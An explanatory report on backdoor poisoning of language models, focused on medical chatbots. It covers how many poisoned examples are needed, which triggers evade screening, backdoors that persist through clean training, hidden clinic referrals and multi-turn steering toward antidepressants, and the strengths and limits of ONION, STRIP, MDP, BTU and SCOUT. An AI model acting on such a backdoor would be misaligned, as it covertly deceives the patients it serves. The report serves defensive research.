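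A backdoored model can also respond to wording that resembles its trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) used file paths containing a company's name as the trigger for a harmful command. At one stage of training, the attack success rate was 92.2% for paths that had appeared in the poisoned data and 92.0% for paths that hadn't. If medical subjects work the same way, a backdoor triggered by eye problems would also respond to eye complaints that no poisoned dialogue mentions, and training on honest answers to those complaints might weaken it.

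### Common and rare triggers from the defender's side

A common trigger affects many patients but is easier to detect. If a hospital chatbot holds 10,000 conversations a month and 4% are about eyes, a backdoor triggered by that subject could affect 400 patients a month. But someone who reads 200 randomly chosen conversations is almost certain to find an eye question. The attacker would also have to plant enough replies in the training data to outweigh the honest ones, so the clinic's name would appear there repeatedly.

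A trigger phrase that occurs in one conversation in 50,000 would affect one patient every five months on average, and a reader of 200 conversations would have a 0.4% chance of seeing it. Sampling conversations is therefore a reasonable check for common triggers but nearly useless for rare ones. A business that wants a steady flow of patients would gain little from a phrase that patients rarely type, so a hospital worried mainly about commercial referrals should probably spend most of its time checking everyday subjects.

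Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of trigger in models with 4 billion parameters. After all the training stages, the attack success rate was 92.7% for the file paths and 10.5% for a rare string of symbols. The comparison isn't clean, because the paths were part of the user's request, while the rare string was in a block of background text attached to an unrelated task. The team counted an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts at the same prompt produced the harmful command, so an average rate of about 8% per attempt could be enough to reach 92.7%.

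### The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share

If extra clean data can't dilute a trigger it doesn't contain, the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, ran the largest experiments at the time on poisoned pretraining, the initial training of a general model on a vast amount of text.

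Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

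In another set of experiments, the team took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text samples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

The fine-tuning experiments are closer to how people build medical chatbots. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later relative of the Llama 3 8B model behind several medical chatbots, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The team then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo the German-switching backdoor. Its attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.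 That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 to 90, depending on how much each training step adjusted the weights. The amount of clean data also had some influence. In the curves the team fitted to its results, the number needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, although the team warns that other formulas might fit equally well.

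The backdoor was hard to detect from the model's behaviour without the trigger. One Llama model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, refused every harmful request with no trigger added and 93% of requests when a similar phrase was added instead. On 100 easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the backdoored one 75%, and one fine-tuned without poison 50%. Because clean fine-tuning lowered the score more in this test, a hospital could not infer an attack just from its chatbot getting worse after fine-tuning.

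Safety rules based on percentages therefore look risky. AI-Medical-Chatbot has 256,916 records, and 90 of them would be 0.035%. A hospital might feel safe if it could trace 99% of those records to real doctors, but about 2,569 would still be untraced.

### How far this applies to medical advice

Souly and colleagues tested gibberish, a change of language and obedience to harmful requests, but not a plausible recommendation inside an otherwise sound medical reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar objection about agents, that teaching a model to write gibberish with 250 documents doesn't prove that the same number could teach a frontier model to steal data by a complicated procedure. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data.

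Results from 2026 suggest that it often does.

| Experiment | Hidden behaviour | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters | Wrong label from a classifier | Reliable from 23 examples |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answer in German | Passed 80% success at 50 to 90 examples |
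| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | Failed with 100 documents, worked with 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B | Command that steals credentials | Failed below 750 examples, commonly worked from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining a model with 4 billion parameters, then further clean training | Command that runs the attacker's program | 1.4% success with 2,500 documents, 10.5% with about 500,000 |

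The 161 runs by Pallakonda and colleagues support the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. The minimum was 750 at every level of clean data they tried. But that is roughly ten times the number GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to start answering in German, so neither 250 nor any other figure can serve as a general safety limit.

Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish attack needed, and the harmful command still appeared for only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This is the clearest evidence so far that a small fixed number of documents is not always enough. However, the figure comes from a single training run, and a run with about 50,000 documents reached only 0.8%, so chance clearly played a part. Unlike the gibberish models, these models also went through several stages of clean training afterwards.

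Fine-tuning can probably teach a chatbot to refer patients to one named clinic more easily than to recommend a different drug for each set of symptoms, because the clinic's name never changes. This remains a guess until someone measures how many poisoned dialogues each takes.

The triggers are another reason for caution. Souly and colleagues used phrases that their clean data almost certainly didn't contain, and Pallakonda and colleagues used a date that was absent from theirs. Words about eyes occur in thousands of clean consultations, so by the dilution arithmetic, clean data should help against a trigger made of such words. Afane and colleagues did use everyday words about vision, but they poisoned 5% to 10% of their data, so their results are weak evidence of what a fixed number of poisoned examples would do in a dataset a hundred times larger. A developer can't rely on a large clean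 dataset for protection, but one with many clean answers on the attacker's chosen subject may offer some.

### Larger models don't seem to resist better

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models are easier to backdoor, even though they may have learned more sound medicine. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack success rate with file paths as the trigger rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a model with 7 billion parameters needed at most 15 poisoned examples for a reliable backdoor, while one with 1.5 billion needed 23. This is likely because larger models learn more from each example.

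In some experiments, model size had no clear effect. Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered requests at both 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Zhan and colleagues tested models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters and found no steady trend in how well a backdoor survived later training. However, their largest model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, which makes the sizes harder to compare. MedGemma 27B and Baichuan-M2 are in the same size range as these models, and these results give hospitals no reason to check the fine-tuning data for either one less carefully.

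### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known work on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They built models with backdoors, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and then put the models through standard safety training. The backdoors persisted, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses recorded replies, worked best against them, particularly in smaller models.

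Newer experiments give more mixed results. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack success rate fell almost to zero. They also trained a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer German questions in English, and between 50 and 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%. But the team knew that the hidden behaviour was to answer in German, and chose examples that contradicted it. A hospital that suspected its chatbot of promoting one eye clinic could train it on eye consultations in which the doctor names no clinic, but without that suspicion it wouldn't know which examples to choose.

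Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models, then tested whether ordinary clean training, done without knowledge of the backdoor, would remove it. At first the backdoor worked in all 100 test cases. Fine-tuning on clean coding tasks reduced the attack success rate to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. The team then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to make successful attempts more likely. The rates afterward were 7%, 20% and 8%. A change of one percentage point is a single test case, so the reinforcement learning had essentially no further effect.

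The size of the first drop is encouraging. The trigger was an odd code comment that the clean tasks had no reason to contain, so by the dilution arithmetic, there should have been no drop. Training on unrelated examples evidently disturbs a backdoor, perhaps because the weights that carry it also serve other purposes. But attackers can prepare for this. When Zhan and colleagues acted as the attacker and adapted the 7-billion-parameter model before release, 74% of attacks still succeeded after the same clean fine-tuning.

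Even a low remaining rate can affect many patients. At 8%, a chatbot that answers 400 eye patients a month would still send about 32 of them to Larkfield.

Hu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per prompt. With that many attempts, their backdoor with file paths had a success rate of 92.0% after clean fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on people's preferences between answers and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Those rates could reflect a success rate of only about 8% per attempt, so their backdoor may have been similar in strength to the other team's, though it appears much more persistent.

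The experiment also showed that testing a model before fine-tuning can miss a backdoor. At that stage, the poisoned models rarely produced the harmful command because they hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the tests. Fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format, and the backdoor appeared. A hospital that tests a downloaded base model and then fine-tunes it should test the finished chatbot again, even if it trusts its own data.

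If a hospital's own fine-tuning data is poisoned, there may be no later training to weaken the backdoor, since fine-tuning is often the last training a model gets. Later training matters more when the hospital starts with a medical model or adapter that someone else trained. Fine-tuning it on the hospital's carefully checked consultations would probably weaken a backdoor. This could work better against a common trigger than a rare one, because the consultations would include honest answers on the same subject. Nobody appears to have tested this with hidden medical referrals.

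## Hidden referrals in seven small chatbots

The published experiment closest to the Larkfield example is by Afane and colleagues, who presented it at a big-data conference in Macau in December 2025. In their Referral attack, words about vision make a medical chatbot recommend one specific provider and offer a link to book an appointment. They planted this backdoor in seven small models and tried to stop it with five screening methods, including their own, SCOUT.

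### How often the attack worked

Afane and colleagues started with about 10,000 dialogues from the AI-Medical-Chatbot dataset and tested poisoning 5%, 8% and 10% of them, or roughly 500, 800 and 1,000. Each dialogue has a single reply, so the share of poisoned dialogues is also the share of poisoned replies.

The team trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for each model, with three passes through the data. It cut off every input after 128 tokens, or roughly 95 English words, so a long message from the patient can leave no room for the doctor's reply. The team ran each experiment five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

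| Model | Approximate parameters | Attack success rate, no defence |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT-small | 117 million | 100% |
| OPT-125M | 125 million | 74.26% |
| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 135 million | 68.44% |
| GPT2-medium | 345 million | 30.67% |
| DialoGPT-medium | 345 million | 100% |
| GPT2-large | 760 million | 70.25% |
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 90.34% |

The average over the seven models is 76%. Afane and colleagues don't specify whether a reply needs the provider's name, the link or both to count as a success.

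Two features of the data may have helped the attack. Many genuine replies send patients to a specialist online, which teaches a model to close with a referral, so the poisoned dialogues only have to change where the patient is sent. The poisoned dialogues may also have outnumbered the clean ones on the same subject. If 4% of the 10,000 exchanges were about eyes, that would be 400, fewer than the 500 or so planted at the lowest share, so the clean examples could have done little to dilute the referral.

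### Why the larger models weren't consistently easier or harder to attack

The success rates don't consistently rise or fall with model size. Microsoft built DialoGPT on GPT-2, so DialoGPT-medium and GPT2-medium have the same basic design and about the same number of parameters. Yet DialoGPT-medium gave the attacker's answer every time, while GPT2-medium gave it less than a third of the time.

The obvious difference is their earlier training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained the DialoGPT models on 147 million exchanges from Reddit comments written between 2005 and 2017. A model that can already reply to messages may only need to learn the new recommendation, whereas GPT2-medium also has to learn how to reply from the same 10,000 exchanges. SmolLM2-135M-Instruct doesn't fit this explanation very well. Its makers had already trained it to follow instructions, but the attack succeeded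 only 68.44% of the time.

The larger of the two plain GPT-2 models was much easier to backdoor, which agrees with most of the evidence from bigger models. But two models can't establish a trend, and the team lists only one learning rate for all its experiments. A rate that works well for one model can leave another undertrained.

The averages may also hide large differences between runs. GPT2-medium's 30.67% could mean that every run produced a weak backdoor, or that one or two runs produced a strong one and the rest failed. Afane and colleagues don't report the spread, which would matter to a hospital because its chatbot comes from a single run.

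### How ONION, STRIP and MDP examine a message

ONION, STRIP and MDP were all designed to examine the text that someone gives to a finished model. ONION, by Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, looks for words that don't belong in their sentence. It uses perplexity, a number that is high when a language model gives the words of a text low probabilities. ONION computes the perplexity of the whole message, p₀, then removes one word and computes it again, pᵢ. The suspicion score of that word is

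fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

ONION repeats this for every word and deletes those that score above a threshold. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without reducing accuracy on normal messages.

In one example from Qi and colleagues, the meaningless trigger "mn" appears in the middle of a film review. ONION deletes it, along with the harmless word "screen". In their experiments, ONION lowered attack success rates by more than 40 percentage points on average and reduced clean accuracy by about one point.

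ONION can miss a trigger word that fits the message, such as "eye" in a message about eyes. Suppose "My left eye is blurry" has a perplexity of 60 and "My left is blurry" has a perplexity of 140. The score of "eye" is then −80, so ONION leaves it in. The method assumes that a trigger makes the sentence around it less predictable, which isn't true of a word that belongs in a patient's ordinary description of a symptom.

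STRIP tests whether a model's answer stays the same when the message is heavily altered. For the text version, described in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) made 100 copies of each input, replaced 70% of the words in every copy with words from other texts, and ran the model on all the copies. An ordinary message loses most of its meaning this way, so the model's probabilities spread over several classes. If a trigger remains in a copy, the model still puts nearly all its probability on the attacker's class.

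Gao and colleagues measure the spread as entropy, H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the probability of class i. With two classes, the entropy is 1 if the probabilities are 50% each and 0.08 if they are 99% and 1%. STRIP averages the entropy over the copies and flags the message if the average is below a threshold. With its better settings and a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of clean texts, STRIP missed between 0.15% and 3.5% of the texts with triggers.

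Those tests used several trigger words per text. But if a patient writes "eye" only once, about 30 of the 100 copies would keep the word, and the other 70 would look like copies of any other message.

MDP checks for a sudden change in the model's output rather than an answer that stays the same. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for models that classify a sentence by filling in a missing word, such as "great" or "terrible" after a film review. The defender needs only a few clean examples, 16 per class in the paper's tests. MDP measures how far the model's probabilities for the missing word in a message are from its probabilities for each clean example. It then hides random words in the message and measures again.

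When MDP hides an ordinary word in a message, the ranking of clean examples by closeness to that message hardly changes, but hiding the trigger changes it abruptly because the trigger caused the attacker's answer. MDP therefore flags messages in which the change varies a lot depending on which word is hidden. In film reviews with rare words as triggers, it missed 1.77% of the triggered messages and wrongly flagged 5.33% of the clean ones.

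Honest medical messages can behave in the same way. If someone writes "My eye hurts" and MDP hides "eye", even a clean chatbot receives a different question.

### How BTU cleans a model during training

A language model first turns each token into a row of numbers called an embedding. In *Backdoor Token Unlearning*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained only a model's embeddings on poisoned data. The embeddings of trigger tokens changed more than those of ordinary tokens, and in one test the gap was about ten times as large as when the researchers trained all the weights.

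The BTU method uses this gap. It trains the embeddings in three rounds and flags the tokens whose embeddings change most. In the flagged embeddings, it replaces only the numbers that changed by more than the average with those of a padding token, a filler with no meaning. The developer then repairs the model with a little clean data. BTU brought the attack success rate below 10% for triggers made of inserted words or sentences.

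Jiang and colleagues warn that BTU can fail when the backdoor isn't much easier to learn than the model's ordinary task. Using it on eye words might also remove some of what the chatbot had learned about eyes, because honest consultations change the embedding of "eye" too, and BTU would overwrite those changes.

### How SCOUT scores a word

Afane and colleagues designed SCOUT to clean the training data before the final model learns from it. The defender first names a target class, the answer an attacker might be promoting. SCOUT then trains a temporary classifier, called a probe, on a subset of the data with equal numbers of examples from each class.

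Next it goes through the training examples in the target class, removes one word at a time and records how much the probe's score falls. For a word w in an example x with target class c, the saliency is

S(w, x, c) = f(x)[c] − f(x without w)[c]

where f(x)[c] is the logit, the raw score that the probe gives to class c before converting scores into probabilities.

Suppose the target class is "reply recommends Larkfield". For the message "My left eye has been blurry since Monday", the probe gives this class a score of 4.1. Without "eye" the score is 1.3, so the saliency of "eye" is 2.8. Without "Monday" the score is 4.0, so the saliency of "Monday" is 0.1. If "eye" has saliencies of 2.4 and 3.2 in two other messages, its average saliency over the three messages is 2.8.

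SCOUT computes such an average for each word and marks the words whose average is above a chosen percentile. It deletes every target-class example that contains a marked word and discards the probe. The developer then fine-tunes the real model on the remaining data. In the team's tests with classifiers, the procedure increased training time by 19% to 32%.

The advantage over ONION is that a word can fit its sentence perfectly and still get a high score. The score depends on whether the word consistently pushes the probe towards one answer, which a trigger must do for the attack to work.

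However, a percentile cut-off always marks some words, even if nobody has poisoned the data. If the target-class examples contain 5,000 different words and the cut-off is the 99th percentile, SCOUT marks about 50 of them. A developer therefore can't treat a marked word as evidence of an attack.

### What remained after each method

The table gives the attack success rate in percent, rounded to whole numbers.

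| Model | No defence | ONION | STRIP | MDP | BTU | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT-small | 100 | 86 | 71 | 58 | 69 | 23 |
| OPT-125M | 74 | 69 | 55 | 40 | 61 | 35 |
| SmolLM2-135M-Instruct | 68 | 63 | 59 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| GPT2-medium | 31 | 0 | 24 | 11 | 20 | 0 |
| DialoGPT-medium | 100 | 78 | 86 | 83 | 89 | 23 |
| GPT2-large | 70 | 55 | 47 | 33 | 77 | 35 |
| Pythia-1B | 90 | 82 | 89 | 74 | 69 | 52 |
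| Average | 76 | 62 | 62 | 49 | 63 | 30 |

SCOUT had the lowest attack success rate on five models, tied with ONION on GPT2-medium and came just behind MDP on GPT2-large. Its lead was large on the two DialoGPT models. But a hospital could not rely on SCOUT alone, because the attack still succeeded between 0% and 52.28% of the time, depending on the model. At the highest rate, a chatbot that answers 400 eye patients a month would send about 209 of them to the attacker's clinic.

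Some of the results are odd. The attack on GPT2-large succeeded more often after BTU than with no defence. If this is chance, differences of about six points elsewhere in the table mean little. ONION completely stopped the attack on GPT2-medium, although it has no obvious way to find eye words and did little for most of the other models. Perhaps the backdoor in GPT2-medium was so weak that almost any disturbance broke it.

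The older methods did much better against the triggers they were built for. Afane and colleagues also tested small classifiers of film reviews and news, in which rare words triggered the backdoor 91% to 100% of the time. ONION reduced this to between 5% and 30%, and SCOUT to between 3% and 24%. SCOUT was least effective when the trigger was a style of writing, which still worked 42% to 67% of the time. In one film-review classifier with rare-word triggers, SCOUT did worse than all four of its rivals, although the team describes it as consistently better.

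### ViralApp and Fever

The other two new attacks target medical classifiers. In ViralApp, the name of a fictional social media platform makes a mental-health classifier label people as psychologically healthy when it should detect social media addiction. In Fever, the word "fever" pushes a classifier with 22 diagnoses towards hypertension. Without a defence, ViralApp succeeded 95% to 100% of the time and Fever 69% to 96%. With SCOUT, the rates were 25% to 44% for ViralApp and 25% to 31% for Fever. SCOUT also raised clean accuracy from 78.76% to 93.89% in one Fever classifier but lowered it slightly in the other two. Removing poisoned data could in principle restore ordinary diagnoses, but Afane and colleagues don't explain why only one of the three models gained 15 points. They also found that full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, made classifiers more accurate than LoRA did but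 easier to backdoor.

### Two different figures for the same attack

The reported success rates for the Referral attack are inconsistent. Afane and colleagues write that the attack peaks at 46% when they discuss how success changes with the share of poisoned data, and they suggest that very specific prompts may not generalise well. But in their main results, the attack's success rate is above 46% on six of the seven chatbots, and reaches 100% on two of them.

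The 46% may be the rate for GPT2-medium alone, which could reach 46% at the largest poisoning share and still average 30.67% over all three shares. The Fever attack fits this reading, since the team reports that its rate climbs to 82%, and only the weakest of the three Fever classifiers has a lower figure in the main results. If this reading is right, the higher numbers summarize the attack better. But the team doesn't say which model produced the 46%, so one set of figures could also contain an error.

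### What the success rates can't show

The team reports both clean performance and attack success rate for its classifiers, but only attack success rate for the chatbots, with no false-trigger rate. A chatbot that recommended the same clinic to everyone, whatever they asked, would therefore score 100%. Clean examples discourage this, but DialoGPT's two perfect scores would be much more informative if the team had also counted referrals in answers to other questions.

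The published results also don't show how good the chatbots' advice was with each of the five defences in place, which someone choosing between them would need to know. A filter that blocked every message about eyes would bring the attack success rate to zero, but patients with a torn retina would get no answer. ONION could also lower the rate by deleting so many words that the chatbot no longer understood the question.

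It is also unclear how the team used methods made for classifiers on chatbots. STRIP needs a fixed list of classes to calculate entropy over, and SCOUT needs a target class, but a written reply has neither. Afane and colleagues describe their experiment as "referral tagging", which suggests that they sorted replies into those with the planted referral and those without. That is reasonable in a test where the researchers already know what they planted. Afane and colleagues leave extending SCOUT to generated text for future work.

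A hospital doesn't know what an attacker has planted, if anything. It could run SCOUT once for every clinic, drug and treatment named in its data, but each run would mark some words, and someone would have to work out which ones mattered. The method is more practical for a hospital with a short list of names it suspects, such as those of local private eye clinics.

Afane and colleagues designed both the attack and SCOUT, the defence that did best against it, and they didn't test an attacker who knew about SCOUT. They published their code and data, so another team could check the results and add the missing measurements.

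### Deleting genuine eye consultations

SCOUT's last step could harm a medical chatbot even when the method finds the right trigger. If the target class contains only replies that recommend Larkfield, deleting those with a marked word does little harm. But a hospital that doesn't suspect Larkfield would have to choose a broader class, such as all replies that send the patient to a specialist, and the deletion could then remove legitimate referrals.

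Suppose its data contains 500 poisoned eye consultations and 400 honest ones, and in 300 of the honest ones the doctor refers the patient to an eye specialist. SCOUT correctly marks "eye" and deletes all 800 replies with a referral. The chatbot learns about eyes from the remaining 100 consultations, where no patient needed to see anyone. It no longer recommends Larkfield, but it may also tell a woman with flashes and specks to wait and see. That could be worse for her than the poisoned answer, which at least urged a prompt examination.

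The hospital could avoid this by having a doctor read the marked examples instead of deleting them automatically. At 30 seconds each, 800 replies would take less than seven hours. The doctor would see the same clinic in 500 of them, and the hospital could remove those and keep the rest. SCOUT would then select the replies to read, and the percentile would determine how many.

### How much small models reveal about current ones

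All seven chatbots are far weaker than the models that hospitals can download today, and few doctors would let one with 117 million parameters advise patients. When such a model names a clinic in every triggered reply, the result shows that fine-tuning can tie a recommendation to a subject, but not that the surrounding advice would be good enough to make the recommendation believable.

Most of the evidence suggests that larger models are easier to backdoor, so the weakness of these models is little reassurance. Xia and colleagues used Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which are much closer to what a hospital might choose, but their attacker promoted an antidepressant instead of a clinic. The screening results may not apply to larger models, which can respond to the meaning of a whole message. In that case, there may be no single word with a high saliency.

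### Why a safety filter passes a polite referral

A safety filter estimates whether a reply belongs to a harmful category, such as encouragement of self-harm. The Larkfield reply belongs to none of these categories, because the harm comes from giving every eye patient the same secretly arranged recommendation.

Afane and colleagues discuss a safety dataset with 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 19 types of harm. Adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who labels one reply at a time can't see that the other replies name the same clinic.

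Safety training could even strengthen the referral. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, and many people would prefer an answer with a named clinic and a booking link to one that only advises seeing a specialist. Afane and colleagues also cite research that found safety training often affected only the first few tokens of a reply, whereas a referral will usually come near the end.

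The team reports no test of a safety filter or safety training against the Referral attack, so these are arguments rather than measurements. Still, a filter that checks only for harmful content probably could not tell the Larkfield referral from an honest one. An operator could more easily decide in advance which providers the chatbot may name and block all others.

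## Steering treatment advice across a conversation

A list of approved clinics would stop the Larkfield referral, but not a counselling chatbot that pushes despairing patients a little further towards medication with each reply, perhaps without ever naming a clinic or a drug. Xia and colleagues built chatbots that do this. Their attacks include multi-turn steering, in which the model continually steers the conversation towards the attacker's goal after the trigger appears, even as the patient's answers change the conversation.

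Earlier work on chatbot backdoors mostly examined only a single reply. Chen, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, reported an attack success rate of at least 96% on four chatbot models with 2% of the training data (apparently measured in dialogues) poisoned. Yang, Hao and Lin, in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2025), also attacked models that developers had fine-tuned on whole conversations. Both studies counted an attack as successful if the model produced the attacker's answer once, so they don't show what a backdoored model does when the patient objects.

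### Two contributors who supply both sides

In the counselling study, two attackers contribute conversations to a training dataset, one as the person seeking help and the other as the counsellor. Both meet the project's entry requirements, so the counsellor may be qualified. Together they control every word of the conversations they submit, unlike the attackers in the work of Weeks and colleagues, who wrote only the users' side. They can't change anyone else's records, don't know which model the developer will train and never talk to its patients. Xia and colleagues assume that the developer accepts some of the attackers' dialogues, and measure what happens next.

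This route is plausible for some datasets, but less so for the two in the main experiments. For *PsyDT*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) paid for 12 text sessions with one professional counsellor and had GPT-4 write 5,000 dialogues in that counsellor's style. For *PsyDial*, Qiu and Lan (2025) started from 2,382 real counselling conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite everything the clients had said to protect their privacy, and asked two expert counsellors to revise the counsellors' side. A colluding pair couldn't simply have sent finished dialogues to either project. They would have had a better chance with ESConv, a set of English emotional-support conversations by crowdworkers, which the study uses in one of its smaller tests.

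The amount of material needed is another obstacle for attackers. The sessions that Xie and colleagues arranged lasted 50 minutes each and cost $2,000 in total. At that rate, 500 sessions would take both contributors about 417 hours and cost the developer about $83,000. Colluders could invent the sessions, but a developer who records who took part in each conversation would still see that one pair had supplied a tenth of the dataset. Limiting the number of dialogues per contributor would be a simple defence, but it wouldn't help if the attacker was the person instructing GPT-4.

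Xia and colleagues used LoRA adapters to fine-tune two general open-weight models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on each dataset, with 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 poisoned dialogues added. The trigger was a Chinese phrase meaning "extremely desperate", which a patient in distress might well type. They tried three attacks and defined success differently for each, so the success rates aren't comparable.

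### A named antidepressant in the next reply

The direct attack succeeds if the model's first reply after the trigger proposes an antidepressant by name. General talk of medication and advice to see a professional don't count. Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, judged the replies, and both had to agree. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, across 134 test conversations.

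| Poisoned dialogues | Llama3, PsyDT | Qwen2, PsyDT | Llama3, PsyDial | Qwen2, PsyDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 8 |
| 200 | 44 | 55 | 69 | 60 |
| 300 | 57 | 81 | 75 | 69 |
| 400 | 80 | 87 | 84 | 78 |
| 500 | 84 | 92 | 85 | 82 |

In one published example, the patient expresses complete hopelessness and the model immediately suggests fluoxetine to relieve anxiety. That is hasty even if an antidepressant might help. According to GPnotebook's summary, the 2022 depression guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, advised against routinely offering antidepressants as the first treatment for less severe depression unless the patient prefers them. NICE clarified its wording on first treatments in October 2025, according to its *Update information*. Someone who feels completely hopeless may have more severe depression, to which this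 advice doesn't apply, but a chatbot can't establish that from one phrase.

The backdoor rarely showed in ordinary conversations, with false-trigger rates of 0 to 0.48% for the direct attack. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also scored ordinary replies from 0 to 3 on two kinds of empathy, on conversational technique and on professional attitude. On PsyDT, the two clean models averaged 1.90 and 1.98, and the backdoored ones between 1.90 and 2.04. The attack also preserved the quality of the PsyDial chatbots, but that quality was already low. Both clean models averaged only 1.23, and on the empathy scales a score of 1 means something vague, superficial or obvious.

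### Counting 500 poisoned dialogues two ways

Xia and colleagues emphasise that the direct attack worked with a poisoning share below 0.6%. They count turns, where one turn is a message from the patient and the reply to it. PsyDT, as they used it, has 4,759 dialogues with 86,054 turns between them. Each poisoned dialogue in the direct attack contains one poisoned reply, so 500 of them come to

500 / 86,054 = 0.58% of turns

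500 / (4,759 + 500) = 9.5% of dialogues

Both figures are correct, but the attacker's required contribution looks much larger as a share of dialogues than as a share of turns. PsyDial's conversations are about twice as long, so the same 500 dialogues make up 0.52% of its turns and 17% of its dialogues. The other two attacks poison 3 and 15 replies per dialogue, which raises their shares of PsyDT's turns to 1.7% and 8.7%, while their share of its dialogues stays at 9.5%.

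The share of dialogues is the more useful figure for a developer who checks data by reading whole conversations. If 9.5% of the dialogues contain poison, someone who reads 30 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned dialogue, but may not recognise it.

Neither share predicts success very well. Poisoned dialogues were nearly twice as common in the PsyDial mixture as in the PsyDT one, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. That fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. But the two datasets have similar numbers of turns, so these results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of turns.

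In the ESConv test, the team added 137 poisoned dialogues, to match the proportion in PsyDT, and the direct attack on Llama3 succeeded 95.5% of the time. On PsyDT, 200 poisoned dialogues gave a success rate of only 44% on the same model. ESConv is a much smaller dataset, and Llama3 may also learn more easily from English than from Chinese. The experiment changed both size and language, so it can't show which made the difference. Developers therefore can't treat the PsyDT figures as the minimum an attacker would need.

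### A path of three replies

In the constrained attack, the model builds up to a drug recommendation over three replies. The first comforts the patient without proposing medication, the second mentions professional or medical treatment in general terms, and the third proposes a particular drug. GPT-4o judged each step, and the attack counted as a success only if all three replies met their criteria.

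With 500 poisoned dialogues, the models completed the path in 57% to 66% of the test conversations, compared with 2% to 19% with 100. These rates are lower than those of the direct attack partly because the models had to get every step right. A model that got each of the three steps right 87% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the path only 66% of the time.

The comforting first reply is weak evidence of an attack because a good counsellor would start the same way, so a reviewer who checked only the reply to the trigger phrase would find nothing wrong. Even with 100 poisoned dialogues, the models passed this step 62% to 78% of the time. In the published example, the patient describes feeling powerless, hears about psychotherapy and medication in general, and expresses tentative willingness before the model names fluoxetine, so the suggestion looks like an answer to the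 patient's own question.

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the path depends on a patient who goes along with it. They don't claim that the attack would work equally well in real counselling, where a patient might ask about side effects or start talking about a divorce.

### Fifteen replies to an unpredictable patient

The unconstrained attack has no fixed path. After the trigger, the backdoored model writes 15 replies to a simulated patient, who can hesitate, argue or refuse. GPT-4o played the patient and judged the replies on PsyDT, and GPT-4o-mini did both on PsyDial. The attack success rate here is the share of all replies that steer the patient towards the target.

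With 500 poisoned dialogues, this rate was 87% for Llama3 and 75% for Qwen2 on PsyDT, and 93% and 77% on PsyDial. The steering also persisted, with all 15 replies meeting the criterion in 57% to 84% of the conversations, depending on the model and dataset.

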